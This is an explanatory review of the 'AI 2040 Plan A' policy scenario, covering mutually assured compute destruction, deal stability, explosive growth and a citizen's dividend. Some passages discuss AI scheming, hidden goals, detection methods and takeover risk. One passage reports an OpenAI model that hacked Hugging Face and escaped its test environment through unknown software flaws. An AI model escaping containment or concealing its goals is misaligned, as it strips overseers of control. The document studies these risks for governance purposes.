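This is a serious problem for a rule that depends on officials being "highly confident". Each rise in the ceiling would soon bring growth and new medicines, while the harm from a mistake might stay hidden for years. People could easily blame ambiguous results on a badly designed test, and sometimes they would be right.

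Total research transparency would make a warning harder to hide, but officials could still ignore it. Ignoring it would be harder if they had written down in advance which results would stop the next rise in AI capability. Greenblatt and Larsen similarly recommend that developers measure the relevant thresholds and watch carefully for when they cross them. Two governments that had agreed to a written rule could also hold each other to it more easily than to a general promise to be careful.

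### Whether the AI systems would be wise enough

An AI could be honest and highly skilled but still bad at philosophy. This matters because after the handover AI would help settle questions such as which experiences are bad and what counts as slavery, and some of the answers could last a very long time.

In a discussion with readers in *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors called the problem "indeed a big concern" and regretted not having thought and written about it more carefully. The author thinks AI might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these questions, but agrees that this may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The plan relies mostly on giving people time. Many would have access to roughly human-level AI for many years and would hopefully make progress.

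A reader in the same discussion described how obedient AI could cause trouble without scheming. In the reader's example, a religious believer tells an AI assistant to keep them faithful for life, and the assistant is good at it. Others copy the practice to prove their loyalty, and eventually large groups can no longer change their minds. Another participant expected this to affect only a small share of people, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by anyone who didn't understand what they were giving up.

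The roadmap treats open-ended conceptual work, including philosophy, as the ability most likely to delay a handover. One test it suggests is to train a model on a limited set of texts and see whether it rediscovers known ideas. This could reveal that a model is bad at philosophy, but it could not show that a model would be right about questions people have never answered, and a handover would depend most on its answers to those questions.

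### Whether 2040 is too early

Ngo advised removing every date after the signing of the deal, because the right pace depends on things nobody can predict, such as progress in alignment and what voters want. He fears that many people will remember only that the plan recommends handing power to AI by 2040. Séb Krier complained that the plan leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true.

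The written plan supports the authors on this point, since it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. It is less certain that governments could extend the pause in practice. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that a hidden project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so, and the deal itself has only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good order. If a hidden project pulled ahead or the deal broke down, governments might have to choose between handing over to AI systems they didn't yet trust and racing again.

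Waiting also carries risks unrelated to the deal. Alexander, who supports the plan, points out that the risk from AI should fall as alignment research continues, while the accumulated risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters rises. Eventually, another year of delay would add more danger than it removed. He expects that point to come after decades, not centuries, and thinks this consideration alone would justify a somewhat longer delay than the others do. By this reasoning, 2040 is towards the early end.

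### How far AI is from this in late 2026

Alexander describes today's AI as slightly misaligned but easy enough to get useful work from. One of Ngo's readers went further, arguing that AI has turned out better aligned than people expected and has caused almost no harm apart from a small rise in cybercrime. Good behaviour by current systems makes the first years of the plan look more workable. It is much weaker evidence about systems clever enough to hide their goals, which are the ones that worry the AI Futures Project.

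The clearest warning is about containment, since the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face escaped its test environment by using previously unknown software flaws. Kokotajlo notes that researchers had already seen each part of this behaviour separately, and that the incident combined them in the real world. The plan's data centres would have much stronger protection than that test did, but for at least five years they would have to contain AI that is better at hacking than the best human experts.

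The methods for detecting hidden goals are also too immature for regulators to base a handover on them today. Greenblatt and Larsen's main hope for avoiding scheming is to experiment on AI that resembles a schemer in some important way. They call this trickier and less well understood than testing whether safeguards work, which they say is itself not very well understood.

The time for improving them may be short. In the roadmap, scheming is expected to become a serious concern once AI makes research staff about three times as productive. On Kokotajlo's August estimates of coding uplift, software engineers would be that much more productive by January 2027. Research involves more than coding, so research staff would probably reach the threshold later, but they could still reach it well before the deal that the scenario places in 2029.

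## Making sure the build-up can be undone

When governments sign the deal in the scenario, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents of compute. By 2034 it has 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. If the deal collapsed, both countries could use all of it to race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

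Plan A therefore tries to make the new hardware easy to destroy, an approach it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive.

### How the destruction would work

The United States and China would each build their new data centres within the other's military reach. The scenario, as quoted by hardlyworking1, has the two governments choose the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". China's new data centres go to Canada, and America's go to Mongolia, which borders China. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy.

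In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes three further parts of the arrangement:

- **Continue messages:** chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival country.
- **Exposed factories:** chip factories and robots stay in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy.
- **Cold storage:** each country keeps a reserve of chips that its rival can't threaten, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

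If the deal ended, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres. Plan A predicts that China would destroy its own chips rather than let America have them. In Mongolia the roles would be reversed, with China moving to seize the American data centres and America destroying its own chips.

Kokotajlo recommends using both the messages and the exposed sites, though he thinks either might be enough. Hackers might find a way around the messages. The exposed sites are crude but hard to fake. They are abroad because Chinese missiles aimed at data centres just outside Washington could easily start a world war. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing a site in Mongolia would be an "off-ramp" from such a war, though he admits it could still lead to one.

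He has several kinds of breakdown in mind. A country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore other countries' threats, or stop letting them monitor its data centres. The two sides might also fall out over something unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan.

Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would want the role because it would give them power over AI. Mongolia, for instance, could ask to own some of the data centres. But a host could destroy the chips on its territory, so negotiators would have to agree on which governments should have that power. Kokotajlo thinks the deal could plausibly fail over this.

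One country has already attacked another's data centres on a third country's soil. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The strikes confirm that such sites are vulnerable, which gives countries a reason not to host them. Because the strikes took place during a war, they can't show that destroying data centres would prevent a war.

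### The resemblance to an earlier proposal

One complaint about Plan A is that it took this idea from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without credit. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in 2025. They argued that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, by quietly corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. They thought the AI superpowers were already in this position.

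MAIM and Plan A's compute destruction both use the nuclear analogy and threaten a rival's AI projects. MAIM is meant to stop a dangerous project. It needs no treaty, and an attacker could hope to keep its own data centres. Under Plan A, governments would agree in advance to make their hardware vulnerable, and would expect any destruction to hit both sides. The destruction is meant to return everyone to roughly the hardware they had before the deal.

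The complaint about credit seems fair. In July, the introduction on the AI Futures Project's front page used the phrase "mutually assured compute destruction" without mentioning MAIM. The authors knew of the earlier proposal, as Larsen linked to it the day after the launch in a list of other plans for handling the intelligence explosion.

### What a collapse would leave behind

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. He calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, within the project's range of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

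The table applies his rule to the 60 billion H100-equivalents of 2034. It leaves out the chips in cold storage and shows how much difference destruction would make.

| Share of chips that survives | H100-equivalents | Compared with 2029 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 billion | 214 times | 9 days |
| 10% | 6 billion | 21 times | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 600 million | 2.1 times | 7 months |
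| 0.5% | 300 million | 1.1 times | 11 months |

Destroying 99 percent of the chips would still leave twice the entire 2029 stock. Getting back to the 2029 level would require destroying about 99.5 percent, which would be hard for a military operation to achieve against an opponent that has had time to prepare. But the table also shows that partial destruction would still be well worthwhile, since destroying even 90 percent would extend the nine days to six weeks.

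The shortest times are the least reliable, because some research steps must happen in sequence however many chips are available, and because the rule comes from estimates about a single tenfold change. Using the full range of those estimates, the nine days could be anywhere from three days to three weeks.

Uneven destruction might be more dangerous than incomplete destruction. Davidson reports that America would hold 80 percent of the cold-storage reserves, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. If the reserves totalled 280 million chips, America would have 224 million and China 22 million. China's 20 percent share of the 60 billion chips would be 12 billion. If 2 percent of those survived and America's whole share was destroyed, China would have about 260 million chips including its reserves, more than America's 224 million.

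Destroying chips also can't undo progress in AI itself. A race that restarted after 2035 would begin with AIs at the level of top experts, so even if governments cut compute back to its 2029 level, superintelligence might be two months away instead of a year. The Consortium's preference for scale over better algorithms would gain some time, because models made capable by enormous training runs might run slowly on so few chips.

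How much the build-up matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without it. Davidson points out that if racing was already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, more speed could hardly make it worse. A faster race could lower the chance of avoiding takeover by at most 10 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimate for an ordinary race, and by at most 55 on Greenblatt's.

### Whether anyone would go through with it

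The threat works only if a country would notice a violation, be willing to destroy the chips and do so in time, and Davidson doubts each of these.

A delay of a few days could be too long if the intelligence explosion took only a week or two. The cheat could keep copying its model weights and algorithms to a safe place, which would give it a head start in rebuilding even if it lost its data centres. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for holes in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. Kokotajlo answers that under total research transparency the logs would appear in public in real time, so somebody would notice almost as fast as possible. That is a good answer for violations that show up in the logs, but it doesn't deal with a cheat that has corrupted them.

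A country that cheats could also disable the chips' shutdown mechanism, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson would forbid countries to station forces near their own data centres. He sees a harder problem once other countries catch up. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach instead of America's, America would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together. This could affect much of the world's compute, since countries other than America and China would hold 45 percent of it. In 2034 that would be 27 billion H100-equivalents, nearly a hundred times the 2029 stock.

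Davidson worries most about whether countries would be willing to destroy a cheat's data centres, and his argument is strong. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Plan A depends on countries being willing to attack, and the same fear would discourage them. A country would also have to destroy the cheat's factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Since the cheat would retaliate, both sides could lose most of their physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia lobbied the American government into removing export controls on its chips, and he expects vastly greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

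Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost of destroying compute is intentional, because otherwise countries would threaten to destroy each other's compute in disputes over tariffs. He wants destroying it to be worthwhile only when the alternative is worse. But he accepts that leaders might be "too chicken" to do it. In his example, a new president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other countries have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they let America go ahead. He considers even this a great improvement on today's race, because everyone would have had years to examine the safety case.

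The threat would become less believable as the build-up grew. Suppose China rates the loss of its new hardware at 30 on a scale where 100 means losing everything. It should then destroy the chips only if it thinks America's project has more than a 30 percent chance of ending in total disaster. If years of safety research had brought its estimate down to 15 percent, it would do nothing. Kokotajlo also expects the loss to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI, which would raise the 30 percent threshold.

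America might have the opposite temptation. Under the deal it would have less than twice as much compute as China, but after mutual destruction it would have ten times as much. A president who wanted to win a race might see some advantage in the deal's collapse, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to object to the terms for cold storage.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but one false alarm could wreck the world economy. The continue messages seem a better place to start. If chips could resume work when the messages resumed, a worried government could stop a data centre for a week while inspectors investigated. This less damaging response would be easier to use, though also easier to abuse in a trade dispute.

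### How the deal might weaken

The AI Futures Project has written a supplement on this subject, "Deal Decline". Lifland puts the risk of the deal failing within five years at 35 to 40 percent, and the authors give roughly even odds of failure within ten. Together, these estimates imply that a deal that survived its first five years would have only about a one in five chance of failing in the next five.

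*AI 2040: Plan A* gives a reason to expect the risk to fall: once lie detection works well, agreements are "more stable than ever" because anyone planning to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test (quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's commentary). This argument depends on lie detectors that may not work by 2040.

Kokotajlo's team has run about ten war games that began with America and China wanting something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, a new American administration lifted the restrictions after a few years, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. In at least one of these games, the players had limited compute without making research transparent, and had made little progress on alignment before the race resumed. Ten games are too few to give a probability, but the cause of failure, a change of president, is a common event.

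On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the Iran nuclear agreement and the START treaties to argue that governments should finish what they want to do with an AI deal within a decade or two. The Iran agreement took effect in January 2016, and President Trump, who had not negotiated it, withdrew the United States in May 2018. Ernest Moniz, then head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called this a decision to violate the deal. An AI treaty signed in mid-2029 that lasted as long would end in late 2031, when, at the scenario's growth rate, the world would have about twenty times as much compute as when the deal began.

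New START, the last of the American and Russian treaties, did better. According to The Moscow Times (2026), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems, and they exchanged more than 10,000 notifications about their forces. CISAC's *New START’s Final Year* credits it with verifiably reducing both countries' strategic weapons to levels last seen in the 1960s. The treaty took effect in 2011 and was set to last ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, it could be extended only once, and Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the extension at the last moment, in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation two years later, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

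New START worked for about 12 years, and a 2029 deal that worked for as long would last until just past 2040. Alexander's precedents are therefore consistent with anything from an early failure to a narrow success, and two cases are too few to tell which is more likely.

New START's ending is more instructive than its duration, because at no point was it obvious that the arrangement was over. Monitoring stopped three years before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/5/26* (2026) listed an Axios report that the two countries were close to an agreement to keep observing it anyway. If an AI deal faded in the same way, leaders would have no clear moment to destroy the data centres, and each month of hesitation would make a secret intelligence explosion easier. Nuclear rivals could tolerate such ambiguity because neither could gain a decisive advantage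 from a few weeks without inspections.

### When building is worth the risk

Larsen sets out the case for building the data centres in the supplement "Plan A Assumptions". As hardlyworking1 summarises it, building has two main costs: it makes mistakes in verification and regulation more harmful, and it speeds up AI research if the deal fails and the data centres survive. Larsen concludes that building is a good idea only if three conditions hold:

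1. Scaling quickly has large benefits, chiefly because hidden projects are a serious concern.
2. Verification is reliable.
3. Mutually assured compute destruction is reliable.

If hidden projects turned out to be small or easy to find, governments would have less reason to hurry and could take longer with fewer chips. If verification was unreliable, every new data centre would give a cheat more chips to misuse. Someone who secretly diverted 1 percent of the monitored chips in 2034 would have 600 million H100-equivalents, 1,200 times as many as the hidden Chinese project has in Plan A's model. If destruction of the chips was unreliable, the build-up would become permanent in practice, because few governments would scrap such valuable hardware as a precaution.

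Destruction looks like the weakest of the three because it depends on a future president being willing to destroy much of the economy. Nobody can test that in advance, whereas engineers can test monitoring equipment on working data centres.

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. The Lightcone variant is similar. A collapse would then be much less dangerous, since companies would need years to build the missing hardware. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with such a plan, and Larsen wrote in *Additional research for Plan A* that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms.

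Kokotajlo still prefers building more chips, partly because governments can't recall algorithms. He suspects that most misalignment risk comes from new kinds of AI, and that running more and larger versions of a familiar kind adds only a little. More chips would also let companies use safer methods even if these took ten times as much compute. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, but thinks researchers will eventually have to align the more efficient, less readable designs anyway.

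Davidson's best argument for starting with software is that it keeps options open. Governments that limit chips at first can build more later if they need them, but governments that build the chips first will struggle to reverse course if they find that they can't rely on destroying them. He somewhat overstates the difference, because years of software progress would also be irreversible, and hidden projects could steal the results. He proposes tighter security and algorithms that work only at large scale, which would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

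Governments could also let the stock of chips grow only as fast as they showed they could shut it down. They might allow a tenfold increase at first, then require each country to prove, by withholding its messages, that it could stop a rival's data centre within hours. If the deal collapsed at that point and every chip survived, Davidson's rule implies that a one-year explosion would take about ten weeks. That race would be dangerous, but much slower than one with 60 billion chips, in which the explosion would take nine days.

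## Growth, lost jobs and the citizen's dividend

If the deal held, chips and robots would make Americans extraordinarily rich, though they would also make its collapse very dangerous. In the scenario, the American economy grows about 50 percent in 2032 and slightly more than 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. Over the same years, most people lose their jobs and come to live on the citizen's dividend, a yearly government payment.

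Kokotajlo and Alexander both use this growth to argue for slowing down. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people who want the abundance have to avoid the risks. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he had been in something like despair, because preventing technological progress is historically one of the worst bets a society can make, yet AI looked too dangerous to leave alone. He thinks Plan A offers a way out because powerful AI, if it is really close, will create enough wealth to satisfy the enthusiasts even on a slow path. For example, he writes, the economist Tyler Cowen could have triple-digit growth in the 2030s instead of double-digit, and the investor Marc Andreessen could have a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050.

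Ordinary forecasts are far lower than the scenario's 80 percent. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The scenario's figure is nearly thirty times the higher estimate.

Alexander compares one group's idea of AI with another's. With the same AI, a race would produce even faster growth than a slowdown for as long as people stayed in control, so slowing down does mean giving up some growth. His argument works best on people who expect moderate benefits from AI, since they could accept that loss and still get more than they hoped for. He concedes that if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters.

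Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress stopped today, the next twenty years would bring a change as large as the internet did. He thinks most people imagine only this kind of future for AI, with more copies of today's models and better software around them, which is why growth of 50 percent a year sounds fantastical to them.

### How AI and robots would produce the growth

Rich economies can't normally grow this fast because they run short of workers. A company can double its machines in a year, but not the trained people who use them. AI removes this limit for office work, because each new batch of chips can run more copies of the same expert. Kokotajlo expects the number of AI workers to double once or twice a year.

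Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes a passage of the scenario with "60 million AI agents running continuously at 20x human speed". They would do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people working around the clock. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so this equals the work of roughly 5 billion employees, or thirty times the American labour force.

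Output grows by much less than thirtyfold because somebody still has to pour concrete and assemble machines. In the scenario, robots do more and more of this work, and they can build the factories that make more robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that this kind of self-replication matters most. Automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automating research, which would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. According to the economist Pascual Restrepo, growth eventually depends on how fast compute expands.

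In the scenario, governments set the main limit on growth. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the Consortium keeps AI-run industry inside special economic zones and lets total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, countries also limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

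These figures fit the scenario's other numbers fairly well. If America keeps its 35 percent share of the world's compute, the world has about 14 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That is 51 times as many as in 2029, or 3.7 times more each year, just under the fourfold cap. Between 2032 and 2034 the total only doubles each year, so something stricter than the cap must be limiting growth by then, perhaps the limit on economic growth.

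At 50 percent a year, output doubles in about 1.7 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5). The table compares the scenario with other estimates from later in this section by applying each growth rate to the eight years from 2032 to 2039.

| Estimate | Growth a year | Time to double | Size of the economy after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, reasonable baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 1.4–1.5 times |
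| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 15% | 5 years | 3 times |
| *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's guess | 30–60% | 1.5–2.6 years | 8–43 times |
| Plan A | 50%, then 80% | 1.7 years, then 1.2 | 92 times |
| Plan A's limit | 100% | 1 year | 256 times |

### How many people would still have jobs

In the scenario, work changes slowly at first. During 2027 and 2028, other professions go through what software engineering is going through now. Kokotajlo points out that there are still plenty of software engineers and they are well paid, but much of their job has become managing an AI agent, which can't yet manage itself.

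In Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, compared with about 60 percent of people over 16 today. Kokotajlo expects the remaining jobs to include work that people value because a person does it, such as making things by hand.

Accounts of the scenario also give figures of 12, 13 and 17 percent. These probably differ partly because they refer to different years, with employment falling fast, and partly because the site has been revised. The percentage also depends on who is counted. If 8 percent of all Americans had jobs, those roughly 27 million people would be 10 percent of adults and 13 percent of people aged 18 to 64. An employment figure from the scenario is therefore hard to interpret without the year, the version of the site and the population it covers.

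The 8 percent may also include people who chose to stop working. In Restrepo's theory, people could still find jobs, but their wages would settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work. Trammell and Korinek think wages could rise or fall. Either way, few people would keep a dull job if the government paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

### Where the money would come from

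The cap on robots and compute also funds the dividend. Companies need permits for compute and for each robot. Because there are far fewer robot permits than companies want, the price of one rises to about $200,000. The American government distributes most of the permit fees to all American adults.

In the current version of the plan, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. In July, Alexander reported that it started at $25,000 in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035. The revised dividend grows more slowly, by a factor of about 22 in three years instead of 64 in two.

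Paying $45,000 a year to each of some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion a year, or 40 percent of what the American economy produces today. Permit fees could cover this. If all 80 million robots needed a permit in 2032, the fees would come to $16 trillion, not counting any payments for compute. If only new robots needed one, and three-quarters of the robots were new that year, the fees would come to $12 trillion.

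The later payments are harder to explain. At $1 million per recipient, the dividend would cost $270 trillion in 2035. If the American economy produces $40 trillion in 2031, up from a little over $30 trillion now, the scenario's growth rates would bring output to $60 trillion in 2032 and $350 trillion in 2035. The dividend would take a fifth of output in 2032, its first year, and more than three-quarters in 2035. July's $1.6 million would have cost $432 trillion, more than the economy's entire output.

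Falling prices may resolve this. Most goods become so much cheaper in the scenario that the government pegs the dividend to compute. Plan A adjusts all its dollar figures for this deflation, so a million dollars in 2035 means what a million dollars would buy at earlier prices. Official growth figures give a product less weight as it gets cheaper, so people's ability to buy robot-made goods could rise much faster than measured output. The dividend still wouldn't give everyone the life of a millionaire today. Kokotajlo expects robots to build good apartments for everyone, but they can't build more beachfront in Malibu, and everyone bidding for it would also have a million dollars.

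A fee on robots would normally be a poor way to raise money because it discourages the investment that creates future wealth. Brookings' *Future tax policy* argues that governments should distinguish between taxing final services and taxing productive capital, and factory robots are productive capital. Under Plan A, however, governments have already decided to limit that investment for safety, so the fee mostly collects what permit holders would otherwise gain from the shortage of robots. It would also give the Treasury an interest in keeping the cap at whatever level raised the most money.

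People in other countries would receive far less, which is dangerous for a reason Kokotajlo gives when he describes an uncontrolled race. An American who loses a job to an American AI company can at least hope for a basic income from Washington, but a Russian who loses a job to the same company can't. Plan A's benefits for countries that join should help, but a large gap in payments would still leave some resentment.

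### Whether an economy could grow this fast

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has dismissed growth on this scale as "science fantasy". The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make a more damaging case because they accept most of what the AI Futures Project believes about the technology. They think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and will continue, but they still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That period ends between 2036 and 2041, so it covers most or all of the scenario's boom.

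Moll and Imas expect long delays before new AI abilities show up in economic output. A common argument for such delays is that growth depends on the parts of the economy that remain slow. If AI made legal advice almost free, people would spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements in it would add little to the economy. Growth would then depend on building sites, hospitals and power stations.

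AI 2040: Plan A answers that robots would speed those up as well, so much of the dispute depends on how soon robots could do ordinary physical work and how fast factories could make them. Factories worldwide had fewer than 5 million industrial robots in 2024, nearly all of them bolted down and doing one task. The scenario has 80 million far more versatile robots in America alone in 2032.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a separate analysis, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if every industry kept today's techniques and replaced its workers. Energy production would double in about four years and again in about two, growing by 19 percent a year and then 41 percent. This supports the general view in Plan A that automation could produce growth no rich country has ever had. But the estimate assumes full automation from the start, and in the scenario AI doesn't match the best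 experts in every field until 2035. Growth of 50 percent in 2032 would therefore require much better techniques as well as more machines, three years before AI reached that level.

*Plan A by AI 2040* finds the scenario's growth too high but more plausible than most forecasts of AI's effects. The 30 to 60 percent in the table is its guess under looser restrictions than the AI Futures Project wants. It also expects robots to spread faster than in the scenario, with a large shock to employment around 2031, and thinks a cap that begins in 2032 would come a bit late.

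The same reader predicts the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over America, while America would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Officials would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Democrats might demand a strict cap to protect jobs, and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. The reader suggests leaving robots out of the main treaty for a year or two. That seems sensible because the chip count and the pause don't depend on them, although the dividend does.

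The best evidence so far for Plan A's position on growth is what customers pay for AI. Kokotajlo says OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled every year for about a decade and would be enormous by the early 2030s if that continued. He estimates that AI able to do every job would earn about $40 trillion a year. But revenue is an imperfect guide to growth, because some of it replaces money customers used to spend on other software or on staff.

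### Living on a payment from the state

Some critics accept that the growth would happen but fear what it would do to everyone who owns no part of it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten expects that if AI takes all the jobs, everyone will end up poor and living on a government handout. In the scenario, a couple would receive a combined $90,000 in the first year, slightly more than the median American household earned in 2024, so they would not be poor. The reader is right, though, that people would be living on a government handout under the plan.

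Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains why dependence could be dangerous even for people with plenty of money. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories needed educated workers in cities, who could organise and strike. Once labour is worth little, a basic income depends on whether the state remains willing to pay it and has power over the companies that own the machines. One remedy under discussion is to give citizens kill switches for some of the machines, which would work rather like a strike.

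Plan A relies on other protections. Dozens of companies would compete, so none could dictate terms to the government, and voters would have good AI advisers to tell them when a proposal would hurt them. These protections would probably work for as long as elections did. They would do less to stop successive governments from each trimming the dividend slightly, because people without jobs could protest and vote but could no longer withhold anything the economy needed. Larsen admits that the team is especially uncertain about how government and society would be organised after advanced AI, which is further outside its expertise.

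In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), who used to run economic policy in the White House, objects to the whole approach and thinks the goal should be full employment. He complains that Silicon Valley promoted universal basic income as a way of living with permanent joblessness instead of preventing it, and he sees the new proposals for an "AI dividend" as the same idea. He is right that work gives people more than money. But full employment is realistic only while there are enough things that people do better or more cheaply than machines. In the scenario, there might still be many in the early 2030s, and a government could use part of the permit fees to subsidise such jobs. By 2036 it would mostly be paying people to do what AI could do better, unless the public preferred to have a person do it.

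### If growth is much lower

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three very different economic paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied that by 2030 output would rise by 8 percent and cognitive employment fall by 4 percent.

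Even the extreme path has much slower growth than Plan A. The two don't contradict each other, because the extreme path ends in 2030 and Plan A's boom begins in 2032, but growth would have to more than triple in those two years to get from one to the other.

Most of Plan A would still work if growth were much lower. Inspectors could still count chips, companies could publish their research, and governments could hold AI at a safe level. A smaller build-up would leave less hardware to destroy if the deal collapsed. Safety researchers would have fewer chips, but the loss might be tolerable. Lifland estimates that takeover risk is lower under Plan A than in a race. If that whole difference came from extra compute, a tenfold shortfall in compute would raise the risk from 28 percent to about 34 percent.

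The dividend would not survive in anything like its present form. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. If the government collected all the income that shifted away from labour, it would have about $4.5 trillion a year at the economy's present size, or $17,000 for each adult. If the economy grew at 4 or 5 percent, companies would probably not want robots badly enough to pay $200,000 for a permit, and the fees might raise very little.

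If AI replaced many workers but added only modestly to output, millions would need help and the permits would raise too little to provide it. Support for the treaty would also weaken, because voters would be living with the losses from AI while their government held back the technology that was supposed to pay for them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) favours policies that hold up across a range of outcomes. By that standard, a government adopting Plan A should set a minimum payment for people who lose their jobs, fund it from ordinary taxes, and treat any permit revenue as extra.

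## How the press and other researchers received it in summer 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, had published a long survey of reactions to *AI 2040* by July 12. He predicted that most people who discussed it would never read it and would know it as five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the world's compute, threaten to destroy that compute if the deal fails, and expect very fast change anyway. The first news stories included only some of these points.

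### What the coverage stressed and left out

Axios published the first report on July 9 and summarized the plan's prescription as "slow everything down". It covered the deal with China and the call for openness, and quoted Kokotajlo's hope that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework". It left out the economic boom and the threat to destroy data centres. Mowshowitz thought the summary was technically right but easy to misread.

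An exchange in thezvi's survey shows how easily short summaries of the plan cause confusion. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok complained that the best plan on offer was still to pause and work out what to do. Larsen replied that the team recommended scaling quickly to expert-level AI "and only then pause". Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation was "Buy Time". He was right that this is the plan's first principle, and Larsen's summary left out the year-long halt to training in 2029.

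On July 10, Semafor took almost the opposite line from Axios. It said the plan was far from anti-AI propaganda and allowed for unprecedented growth, and it asked whether prosperity would win more support for AI safety than fear had. It mentioned "pretty far-out ways" of stopping cheats but did not describe them or mention the handover to AI in 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team would probably annoy many people "due to clumsy framing".

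Alexander's introduction on Astral Codex Ten was much fuller and included the handover. He borrowed Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the outcome. On that view, readers need only prefer Plan A to whatever an unprepared government would improvise, even if they think the plan is unlikely to happen.

Mowshowitz recommended reading the plan but did not endorse it. He listed ten common objections and took it as a good sign that many came in matching pairs, such as "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". This is poor evidence in the plan's favour, because those two objections don't contradict each other the way "too fast" and "too slow" would. Both governments could refuse to sign, and the deal needs both.

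Kokotajlo expressed doubts and qualifications in two long interviews. In the 80,000 Hours conversation of July 27 and 28, which Rodriguez and Cox summarised, he said of alignment and the other dangers, "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He also compared the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, more than to a treaty that leaders sign and take home. In a Lawfare interview recorded on August 3, he said that governments could carry out Plan A without the threat to destroy data centres, though at greater risk. His host, Kevin Frazier, liked scenario scrutiny most and promised to set it as an exercise for his law students.

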